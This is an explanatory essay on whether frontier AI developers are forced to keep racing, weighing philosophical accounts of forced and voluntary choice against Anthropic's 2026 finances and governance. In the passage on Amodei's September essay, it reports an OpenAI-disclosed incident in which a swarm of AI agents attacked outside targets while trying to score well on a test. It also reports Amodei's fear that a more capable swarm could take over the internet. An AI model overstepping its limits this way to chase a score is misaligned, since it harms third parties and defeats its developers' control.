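# Whether AI developers are forced to race, and what counts as an unforced pause

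## Why do AI developers say they cannot stop alone?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known ones in 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. During the year, executives and staff at several of these companies publicly warned that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could control, and they gave competition as the reason no company slows down alone. Anthropic also stated that a single company could stop immediately. These claims could both be true, depending on what people mean when they say a company "cannot" stop and on what it would be stopping.

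In this debate, racing means developing AI as fast as possible because rivals are doing so or may do so. A pause temporarily stops a stated activity, while pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. In a lone pause, one developer pauses while its rivals continue, and in a joint pause, several developers pause under shared conditions.

### What the companies compete for

The most obvious prize for AI developers is money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) described a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' cash. He judged that Anthropic was winning in September, when it was preparing to list its shares on the stock market, boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, and had made a profit two quarters in a row. Fortune (2026) had put the company's value at almost $1 trillion in June. OpenAI was also heading for a listing,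 but said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Past spending adds to the pressure. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post supporting a slowdown, raises the concern that the two leading companies have debts to pay off and valuations to justify.

Leading the field also brings influence, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats as a reason for the company to exist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a "Race to the Top" in which a successful company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it so as not to lose recruits or customers. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice won them over. Amodei conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the method works to some extent for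 a company that is not in the lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, used both concessions to argue that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also run the Race to the Top, and that this is not worthwhile if its safety practices are inadequate anyway.

Countries also compete, and the US government does not want to lose its lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause for that reason. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Bessent was speaking of the United States, however, and a company's reasons for not pausing may differ from its country's.

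### What a pause can stop

A developer does at least four things that it could suspend separately. It trains stronger models, which takes very large computations on specialised chips. It uses its existing models to help build their successors. It releases new models to the public, and it keeps selling old ones.

Suspending one of these may leave the others untouched, and the effects differ a great deal. In November 2026 Anthropic took two measures on its own. It delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, and it adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period before a new model may help develop the next. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) reported estimates for both from his group's model of AI progress. The model estimated that the six-week delay put off dangerous capabilities by a median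 of only two to three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thought this figure slightly too low. The waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid acceleration, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates have wide uncertainty, but they show why one can't judge a pause by its length without knowing which activity has stopped.

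Holding back a release can have even less effect on the pace of research, because the company can still use the model to speed up its own work. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the company had told the public about it. In a poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June, reports this figure and adds that the true gain was probably somewhat lower.

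Withdrawing a model already on sale differs from delaying a release because it cuts off income at once. Both happened in mid-2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that existing Anthropic models had been suspended and that the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had been delayed. The US government was involved in both.

### The claim as developers made it in 2026

In their June essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They granted that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but they thought the trend pointed towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor with no human help. They wrote that this could bring great benefits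 but also raise the risk of people losing control.

In their essay, Favaro and Clark argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that society and safety research could catch up. Their request was narrower than the call for an industrywide pause that Fortune attributed to Anthropic in June. For a pause to count, they wrote, several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Such checks are hard to build because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if the means of checking existed and other developers at or near the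 frontier verifiably did the same.

The two authors wrote that a pause by one developer is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", since it would change which company is in front without starting the wider public deliberation they thought was missing. They also feared that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools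 for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder pointed out that they called for the ability to slow development, not for a stop or a pause.

The list of signatories had 1,134 people that day, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 267 were anonymous, and 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories were a small minority of each company's workforce, about 10% at Anthropic and 3% at OpenAI by one count that Mowshowitz quoted, but they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

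The signatories chose the word "pressure", and others soon put the point more strongly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* said the signatories had acknowledged that no single developer "can afford" to slow down alone. In The Decoder's summary of the argument, no company or country *can* slow things down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that no individual actor is "willing" to stop unilaterally. A company can resist pressure if it accepts the consequences, and unwillingness describes the company rather than its situation. Only The Decoder's version, taken literally, leaves a developer with no option, and even that version could mean that one company slowing down would not slow the field.

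In September, Amodei went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must now improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he was alarmed by an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, while trying to score well on a test. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm, equally out of line with its developers' intentions, might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

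Amodei distinguished pacing AI development from halting it. Under pacing, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that current models are worth studying, and that spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the risk.

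His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as these can be verified.

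For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, as ABC News reported. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

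Anthropic committed to taking the first step, bringing in outside evaluators, immediately and on its own. Evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify but do not themselves slow development. The limits on speed were in the other two steps, and they depended on rivals and governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the first step and said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

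By the end of November Anthropic had delayed the training run and adopted the waiting period, and Amodei had outlined legislation to bind the whole industry. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

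Part of the tension goes away if we distinguish stopping the whole field from stopping one company. Amodei called it infeasible to stop AI development everywhere, or at least across many companies, whereas the promise in brackets concerned Anthropic. He could consistently hold that nobody can halt the field and that his own company can leave it. But then the infeasibility of a general halt does not explain why Anthropic keeps going. The three reasons he gave in that sentence all bear on whether stopping is desirable, and the last, his belief that AI can be built safely, has nothing to do with competition.

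### Four meanings of "we cannot stop"

A developer that says it cannot stop may mean that it is *unable* to, and so is forced to continue. Anthropic rejected this claim for lone pauses when it called them achievable immediately. Associated Press journalists observed in the ABC News report that leading developers could in theory slow their models' progress at any time. According to Lawfare, a unilateral pause raises little antitrust concern because it involves no agreement between competitors.

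More often, developers mean that stopping would do them too much harm. "Intense competitive pressure" fits this meaning best, as does Axios's "can afford". A developer that stopped could lose customers, investors, a share listing and perhaps the company itself. This is also a claim about being forced, because people ordinarily say that someone had no choice when every alternative was unacceptable, although philosophers disagree about how bad an alternative has to be. Whether the claim is true depends on how much a pause of a given kind and length would harm the developer.

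Another argument is that a lone pause would change nothing, since rivals would carry on and reach the same capabilities. Anthropic's published view is weaker. It says a lone pause accomplishes "much less" than a joint one, which is still something. Lifland and his colleagues expect more from going first, at least for a country. They want AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the other side is serious before negotiations begin. Even if they are wrong and a lone pause would achieve nothing, a company could still choose to pause, so it is not forced to continue.

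Finally, a developer may mean that stopping *would make things worse*. Favaro and Clark have this worry about the least cautious developers, and Amodei has it about authoritarian states. Bessent said "can't", but his reason, that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters", is an argument that the United States should not pause. A developer that continues on these grounds is choosing the outcome it thinks is better and could choose to stop, so this is not a claim about being forced.

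## When is a choice forced?

Developers who say they cannot stop mean that the consequences of stopping leave them no real choice. Philosophers have argued over claims like this for decades, though usually about poor workers rather than rich companies. In the standard case, a worker takes a dangerous job because the alternative is hunger. Many people would say the worker was forced to take the job, even though no one used physical force.

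We can compare the rival accounts using a hypothetical developer, Alder. Alder considers pausing alone, which would mean training no stronger models for a year while still selling its existing ones. It expects to lose half its customers within that year because its competitors will offer better models. The competitors break no law and threaten nobody. Alder decides to keep training.

### Being forced and being free

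G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher who wrote about whether workers are forced to sell their labour, held that a person is forced to do something when they have no reasonable or acceptable alternative. A person can therefore have alternatives and still be forced. For example, a worker who could beg or starve instead of taking a job is forced to take it because both alternatives are so bad.

This definition implies that people can be forced to do only what they are free to do, which sounds like a contradiction. If Alder is forced to keep training, then it does keep training. Nothing therefore prevents it from training, so it is free to train. Similarly, a robber can force a cashier to open the till only if the cashier is able to open it, so a shop that gives its cashiers no key protects them from this kind of force. The robber takes away the cashier's acceptable way of leaving the till shut.

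Being free to race doesn't show that an AI developer is unforced, since it would be free to race even if it were forced to. Being able to pause tomorrow doesn't show it either. When Anthropic's Favaro and Clark called a lone pause achievable immediately, they granted that an alternative exists, but under Cohen's definition a developer is still forced to race if that alternative is unacceptable.

Whether Alder was forced to keep training therefore depends on what losing half its customers would do to it. If Alder could carry on as a smaller company, it had an acceptable alternative and was not forced. If the loss would destroy the company, it has a much better case that it was forced. On Cohen's account, it doesn't matter that its rivals acted lawfully.

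### Whether the rivals acted within their rights

Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who defended a minimal state, thought that bad alternatives alone never make a choice non-voluntary. In his view, whether a choice is voluntary depends on what narrowed the options. If nature did, the choice is voluntary. Someone who would prefer to fly somewhere unaided but has to walk still walks voluntarily. If other people's actions narrowed the options, the choice is non-voluntary only if those people had no right to act as they did.

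Nozick illustrated this with twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable woman and man choose each other, so nobody else can marry them. The next two do the same, and so on down to the last woman and man, who can marry each other or nobody. They may dislike that choice, but Nozick concluded that they marry voluntarily, because everyone ranked above them only exercised a right to marry whom they pleased. He said the same of a worker who must take a job or starve, as long as everyone whose choices shaped those options acted voluntarily and within their rights.

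On this account, Alder's choice to keep training is voluntary, and would be even if a pause meant bankruptcy. The choice would not be voluntary if Alder could have survived a pause but no longer could because a rival had sabotaged its data centres or stolen its models.

But Nozick meant moral rights, which a lawful act may still violate. Some critics of the race believe that training ever stronger models exposes everyone to a risk of catastrophe that nobody has agreed to bear. If they are correct, Alder's rivals may have no right to race even though no law forbids it, and Alder's choice could be non-voluntary. This argument would do little to help Alder, because it trains the same kind of models and so would have no right to race either.

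Cohen objected that Nozick's account has absurd results in other cases. It implies that a justly imprisoned murderer is not forced to stay in prison, because the guards act within their rights. Most people would say that the murderer is forced to stay and that the force is justified. Pascal Brixel makes a related complaint in *Freedom* (2020), a dissertation on coercion and work. He argues that theories that explain the wrong of coercion by some independent wrong fail to explain how coercion makes its victim unfree.

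Libertarians often defend the free market by saying that people enter its exchanges voluntarily. If "voluntarily" already means "without anyone violating anyone's rights", that defence is circular, because it relies on the account of rights it is meant to support. A developer who defended competition by saying that everyone in it acts voluntarily, in the same sense, would also be arguing in a circle.

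### The reason for the choice

Serena Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argued that libertarian defences of the unregulated market depend on Nozick's account of voluntary choice, and that this account contains fatal mistakes. Under her own definition, which does not refer to rights, a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because they believe their alternatives are unacceptable. She judges acceptability by an objective standard, and suggests using well-being. Peter Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that an alternative would fail this standard if it required someone to go without food, water or shelter.

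Olsaretti separates voluntariness from freedom with two examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert and wants to leave, but she knows she would die on the way, so she stays. Nobody prevents her from leaving, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence she could never get through, and she is happy there. She is unfree to leave, but she stays voluntarily, because the fence is not her reason for staying. Nozick would have to say that Daisy stays voluntarily too, since the desert is a fact of nature.

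If Alder resembles either of them, it resembles Daisy. Nobody is preventing it from pausing, so whether its choice is forced depends on whether it keeps training because of what would happen to it otherwise. In Bornschein's summary, a worker whose only alternative is starvation still works voluntarily if they would have chosen the job anyway. Similarly, even if a pause would certainly ruin Alder, it could still be training voluntarily if its executives wanted to build the most capable AI in the world and would have kept training for that reason even if pausing would not have harmed them.

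Developers usually give several reasons at once. In November 2026 Amodei justified continuing partly by the benefits of AI and by his belief that it can be built safely, and these reasons would remain even if Anthropic lost nothing by pausing. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2008) refines Olsaretti's definition to cover such mixed cases. He argues that an act is non-voluntary only if the person does it solely because the other options are unacceptable. If the person also has a moral reason that would have been enough on its own, the act is voluntary. By this test, any developer that says it would build frontier AI even without competitors has given up the claim that competition forces it to, however strong the competition is, though it might still claim that competition forces it to go so fast.

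The executives' beliefs also matter, as Colburn shows with two examples of bank robberies. Hilda, a bank manager, opens the safe because she believes the robber's gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could safely have refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. Later the same robber threatens Grace, who has heard Hilda's story and thinks the gun is empty again. She opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. This time the gun is loaded, but Grace acts voluntarily because the danger has nothing to do with why she opens the safe.

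Alder's executives could be in Hilda's position. If they sincerely believed that a pause would destroy the company, and kept training for that reason alone, they acted non-voluntarily even if the company could have survived with half its customers. The definition is therefore rather lenient toward people who are too pessimistic about their options. Colburn answers that people may be to blame for failing to inform themselves earlier, but he treats this as separate from whether the later choice was voluntary. A board that never worked out how a pause would affect the company could be to blame in this way.

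Bornschein accepts Olsaretti's definition for the sake of argument, but disputes her conclusion that libertarians who adopt it should support regulation and a safety net so that everyone has acceptable options. He replies that when someone takes a job in order to survive, it does not mean that anyone has interfered with them. The same applies to Alder. If it keeps training only because it fears ruin, it may be acting non-voluntarily, but it does not follow that its rivals have done anything to it or owe it anything.

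### Obstacles and prevention

Cohen and Olsaretti ask whether the alternatives are good enough. Other philosophers ask what counts as a constraint on freedom, and for them the size of Alder's loss matters less than where it comes from. In *Constraints on freedom*, David Miller (1983) held that an obstacle limits a person's freedom only if someone else is morally responsible for it. If the wind blows a door shut and traps a person in a room, the person is unable to leave but not unfree to leave. The person becomes unfree if a caretaker who has a duty to check the room doesn't come, because the caretaker is then responsible for the door staying locked.

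Someone can be responsible for an obstacle without being in the wrong. A judge who justifiably sends a burglar to prison is responsible for the burglar's confinement, and the burglar is still unfree. Miller thus avoids the absurd result about the justly imprisoned murderer. He also allows that an obstacle may make an action burdensome without making it impossible, so the loss of half its customers could in principle make Alder unfree to pause.

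Whether losing customers makes Alder unfree to pause depends on what others owe Alder. If companies owe their competitors nothing beyond obeying the law, no one is responsible for the obstacle, and Alder is free to pause. But if developers have a duty to hold back when one of them stops for safety's sake, or governments have a duty to make stopping affordable, then someone is responsible, and Alder is to that extent unfree. Miller's account can't settle which is right, since that requires a theory of obligation, and people who disagree about what competitors owe each other will also disagree about who is free.

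Defenders of a strict negative view of freedom, the best known of whom are Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, want to avoid this dependence on morality. Steiner holds that a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's action makes it impossible, a definition that Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Comments on Hillel Steiner’s Essay on Rights* (1996) quotes and criticises. Difficulty or harm short of impossibility doesn't make a person unfree. Steiner argued in *Individual Liberty* that a threat therefore leaves a person free to do what it is meant to deter, because the person can still do it and take the consequences.

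The strict view also keeps freedom separate from desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the usual argument. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a slave could become free by learning to want nothing more than slavery allows. Defenders of negative freedom therefore define it as the absence of obstacles to whatever a person *might* want to do. Under this definition, a developer is no less free to pause because it badly wants to win. If the government seized its data centres, the developer would be unfree to train models in them even if it had no wish to.

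On the strict view, Alder is free to pause, even if pausing would lose it every customer. The reviewer of Steiner's book objects to the requirement that another person must cause the impossibility, because someone who accidentally locks themselves in a cell seems just as unfree to go to the theatre as someone locked in by a guard. Alder would still be free to pause without that requirement, since nothing makes pausing impossible.

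Carter and Kramer can still explain why threats and competition seem to restrict people, because they consider combinations of actions as well as single ones. A person facing a robber is free to keep their money and free to stay alive, but not free to do both. Similarly, Alder may be free to pause and free to keep serving all its customers, but its rivals' better products make it impossible to do both. The rivals therefore reduce Alder's overall freedom without removing its freedom to pause.

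A costly pause could also reduce Alder's freedom later. Many theorists of negative liberty hold that a lack of money restricts freedom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who tries to leave a shop with a jacket they haven't paid for will probably be stopped. Similarly, if a year's pause left Alder unable to pay for computing power, data centre owners would keep it out, and it would be unfree to resume training on the same scale.

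The strict view is compatible with Cohen's account. Cohen never claimed that someone who is forced to do one thing is prevented from doing another, and Olsaretti defines freedom in the strict way and then adds voluntariness as a separate idea. One can agree with Steiner that Alder was free to pause, and with Cohen that it might have been forced to continue. So people who say that a developer "could stop at any time" and people who say that it "has no choice" may both be right.

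Brixel takes a much more demanding idea of freedom from Aristotle and Marx. He argues that people do something freely only if they do it for its own sake, so even well-paid work is unfree if they do it only for the money. By this standard, a company that trained models purely for profit would be acting unfreely whether or not it had rivals. The account may therefore reveal something about commercial life in general, but it can't show whether competition makes a company less free.

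### What makes an alternative unacceptable

Cohen's and Olsaretti's accounts both need a standard for acceptable alternatives, but neither gives a complete one. Colburn's refinements come closest. He starts from Olsaretti's requirement that the standard be objective, so a party guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still chooses it voluntarily. He adds that an option is unacceptable only if it involves serious harm to the person, beyond what anyone could reasonably expect them to bear. Each option must also be judged on its own merits, so an option does not become unacceptable because another is so much better that refusing the better one would be irrational.

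Lower profit clearly fails this test. If a pause reduced Alder's profit from enormous to moderate, its shareholders might think it foolish to pause, but they would be comparing a good outcome with a better one. Losing half its customers also fails the test if Alder can survive on the other half. It may have done well with that many two years ago. But if it has since signed long data centre contracts that it can pay for only at its present size, the same loss could bankrupt it.

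Losing first place is harder to judge, because people in the industry often speak of it as a disaster. But only one company can hold first place. Steiner similarly points out that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete in the 1990 Wimbledon men's singles, but could not both have been free to win it. If second place were unacceptable, every developer except the leader would always be in an unacceptable position, whether it paused or not. A company that says it must be first therefore seems to be limited by its own preference, like the guest who will drink only champagne.

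A developer might answer that the leader in AI will take the whole market, so the company in second place will not survive. This may or may not be true, but it changes the argument, because the harm is now the company's failure, and first place matters only as a way to avoid it.

Ruin is the best candidate for an unacceptable alternative, but ruin that is a year away may not force a choice now. Colburn discusses a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol because continuing would lead to an early death. He argues that this decision is voluntary, because a long-term choice is non-voluntary only if the part carried out now is non-voluntary. One more drink probably wouldn't kill the drinker, so choosing not to have one today is not a choice to avoid death. Similarly, Alder could stop training this week without being ruined by next week, so by Colburn's reasoning it would be forced to resume, if at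 all, only when its reserves were running out.

This argument favours short pauses, but it is limited because some losses come at once, for example if investors withdraw on the day Alder announces a pause, or if a large customer signs a five-year contract with a rival that month. Alder would then have to show that even a brief pause would cause a loss it couldn't recover from, not just that a pause of unlimited length would eventually ruin it.

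Several developers say that their mission is to make the arrival of advanced AI go well, and that this mission would fail if they fell behind. The harm they have in mind would fall mainly on the rest of the world, and Colburn argues that moral reasons of this kind never make a choice non-voluntary. He imagines a strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond and jumps in because walking on would be morally unacceptable. If that reason made the rescue non-voluntary, the swimmer would deserve no praise for it, and the same would be true of many of the best things people do. In Colburn's view, people are forced by the prospect of awful consequences for themselves, which the swimmer doesn't face.

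Colburn tests this against a contrary case. Carlos takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve, so he acts non-voluntarily. Suppose he could instead grow coca for the drug trade in decent conditions, but refuses because he thinks it wrong. It seems strange that an offer he finds repugnant could make his choice of the farm job voluntary. Colburn accepts this result, arguing that Carlos deserves praise for refusing and that we can have other reasons to improve his working conditions.

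In a reply to Colburn that is also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti agreed with him about the role of beliefs but argued, against him, that the moral character of the options should be able to affect whether a choice is voluntary. If she is right, a developer that sincerely believed that pausing would hand the technology to someone reckless might have no acceptable alternative to continuing.

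Colburn's position seems better for judging developers. Leaders who keep training for the good of humanity usually want credit for that decision, and they can't easily take credit while saying they had no choice. The mission may still give them a good reason to continue, but they should then defend it as a reason that others can examine, including the prediction that someone worse would otherwise take the lead. Colburn does allow for harm to other people whose well-being a person treats as their own, which could help these leaders. That would naturally cover a founder's family and perhaps close colleagues, but extending it to all of humanity would be a stretch, because almost any moral reason would then count as a personal one.

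### A company's ruin and a worker's hunger

Applying the word "forced" to AI developers may seem to stretch it too far from its central cases, such as a worker who will go hungry without wages. A company feels nothing, and the people behind a frontier developer are very unlikely to go hungry if it fails. Its engineers can find other jobs, and its investors usually own other things. If well-being is the standard, as Olsaretti suggests, it is hard to see whose well-being would fall below any reasonable threshold.

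Nozick's discussion of workers also supports this objection. He was criticising the Marxist argument that workers are forced to deal with capitalists because they have no savings and must eat before they could sell anything they made on their own. Nozick replied that many workers by then had personal savings and that their unions had large pension funds, so they could wait. Whether or not this reply was fair to workers, it applies much more strongly to a company with billions in the bank. Unlike a person who has run out of food, such a company can wait while its reserves last, even if it loses customers.

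The best reply is that organisations can lack acceptable alternatives in their own way. People naturally say that a bankrupt airline was forced to cancel its flights, even if its shareholders could still meet their basic needs. An organisation that can't pay its staff and suppliers ceases to exist as something that can act, so its need for money is at least comparable to a basic need. The reply also fits Cohen's definition, which depends on whether there is an acceptable alternative, not on whether anyone is hungry.

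The reply works for a developer facing ruin, but it doesn't help one facing only lower profit or the loss of first place, since a company can survive both. It also leaves open whether a company's survival deserves the same protection as a person's. Colburn's threshold depends on what one can reasonably expect someone to bear, and for a company that seems to vary with what it does to survive. Suppose a drug maker learns that its only product may be killing patients, and that it will go bankrupt if it stops selling it. Few people would accept that it was forced to keep selling, because they expect a company to close rather than survive that way. If Alder's executives believe that training stronger models could endanger a great many people, their company is closer to the drug maker than to the airline, and others might reasonably expect it to accept even certain bankruptcy.

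## What would a developer lose by pausing alone?

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish accounts of a kind that OpenAI still keeps private. These accounts allow a rough estimate of what a developer would lose in a pause like Alder's, in which it stops training stronger models but keeps selling its existing ones while rivals continue training. Some losses would begin within weeks and others only after a year or more, so the total depends heavily on how long the pause lasts.

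### Revenue and customers

Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Pausing training would not reduce this revenue at first, because the models on sale would work as well as before, but customers would start to leave when rivals released better ones. Many could leave quickly, since 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year came from pay-as-you-go services (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*).

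Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how customers react to a weaker product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that Anthropic's models had problems in those months and that the company struggled relative to OpenAI. Its revenue still grew by 47%, down from 144% growth the quarter before. Anthropic kept releasing models throughout, so a pause would be a much bigger setback, but the quarter suggests that a developer in a fast-growing market could fall behind for three months and grow more slowly without losing existing sales.

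A year-long pause would be much worse. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and a company selling year-old models would have to cut prices further. If Anthropic lost half its revenue, it would take in about $8.5 billion a quarter. That is nearly twice its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but its operating expenses have since risen to $17.5 billion a quarter, so at that level of spending it would lose about $9 billion a quarter.

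### Contracts for computing power

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion through 2045, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Some of the contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argues that such contracts make any interruption dangerous because they leave the company with no slack. But the essay appeared before Anthropic published its accounts, which show a good deal of slack in the short run.

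Only $69.8 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. If Anthropic sold nothing during that year, kept spending at its third-quarter rate and paid the $69.8 billion on top, it would need about $140 billion, a figure that counts some computing costs twice. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Lenders might withdraw the credit if sales collapsed, but Anthropic was also about to raise roughly $79 billion from its listing, and seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, had agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*.

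A three-month halt might even save money. Anthropic normally books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, but third-quarter demand exceeded its plans, and it took a $5 billion charge for hardware bought at short notice and at a premium (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). During a halt, chips that had been training a new model could serve customers instead, so the company could buy less of this expensive capacity.

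After the first year, Anthropic can't afford its contracts unless it keeps growing. About $447.5 billion of the commitments fall in the period up to 2030, which leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from late 2027. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $68 billion a year. It could avoid some of these payments, because contracts worth $213.8 billion either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions not yet met.

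### Investors

Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, a valuation that depends on enormous growth. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that even the $965 billion valuation in May would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least five times the current rate. Investors might treat a three-month pause as a delay, especially if the company gave an end date. After a year without a new model, many would probably conclude that the growth wasn't coming.

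If a listed developer paused alone, its shares would fall, perhaps very far, but it would keep the money it had already raised. The fall would hurt it mainly when it next needed capital, and by making its employees' stock worth less. A developer that has yet to list, such as OpenAI, has more to lose, because a pause could prevent the listing altogether. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) mentioned reports in July that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027, which at least suggests that it could wait.

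### Staff

Rivals offer AI researchers high pay. According to Karpf, Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and its competitors have offered top engineers eight or nine figures. Researchers who joined to build the most capable models might accept such an offer if their employer paused, and they would take their knowledge with them. The listing may make leaving easier, since many employees' shares are now worth enough that they no longer need the job.

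Other staff might stay because of a pause. Amodei says that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and about a tenth of its workforce signed the July statement on pacing. During a three-month pause, the company could move idle researchers to safety work or to improving existing products, and few would have much reason to leave. The effect of a year-long pause on staff is harder to predict because no frontier developer has stopped training for that long.

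### The lead over the next rival

A developer that paused alone would first risk losing its lead, because leads are small. Deutscher noted that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. Opus is not Anthropic's strongest line of models, but the company's difficulties over the summer also show how quickly a lead can shrink. A developer a few months ahead would probably lose its lead during a three-month pause.

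A developer's ability to catch up after pausing alone depends partly on what its researchers did during the pause. In a video for investors, partly transcribed in *Anthropic’s IPO roadshow video* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained that the company looks for "compute multipliers", techniques that get more out of the same chips. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that once needed 100 units of computing power needs only 25. Multipliers combine, so a rival that found two fourfold multipliers during a year's pause could do sixteen times as much with its chips. The paused developer would have to find or copy both. It would fall less far behind if it halted only its large training runs and let this research continue, as Anthropic did during its six-week delay.

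Anthropic has told investors that falling behind could be very serious. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. If that is right, a year's pause at the wrong time could be impossible to make up. But a prospectus is meant to warn buyers of anything that might go wrong, and the industry's history so far suggests that a developer can catch up. Anthropic began in 2021, well behind OpenAI, and overtook it in value in May 2026.

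### Who could order a pause, and who could punish it

A chief executive can decide whether to stop a training run, and a board can replace a chief executive whose decision it opposes. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the trust has gained powers to oversee finished models but none to decide whether the company builds the next one. The trust could still appoint directors who would order a pause.

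The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public shareholders divide the rest, and the company warned them that they generally won't be able to change the result of any vote. They would gain influence if the founders disagreed about a pause, because the founders' share follows the public's votes when most of the founders can't agree.

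Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. A pause that the trust wanted and everyone else opposed might therefore not last. But if the founders and the trust both wanted one, shareholders could do little except sell. In KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Reuters journalists similarly described the company as insulated from investor pressure. Google and Amazon have more influence as suppliers of computing power than as investors, since their shares carry almost no votes.

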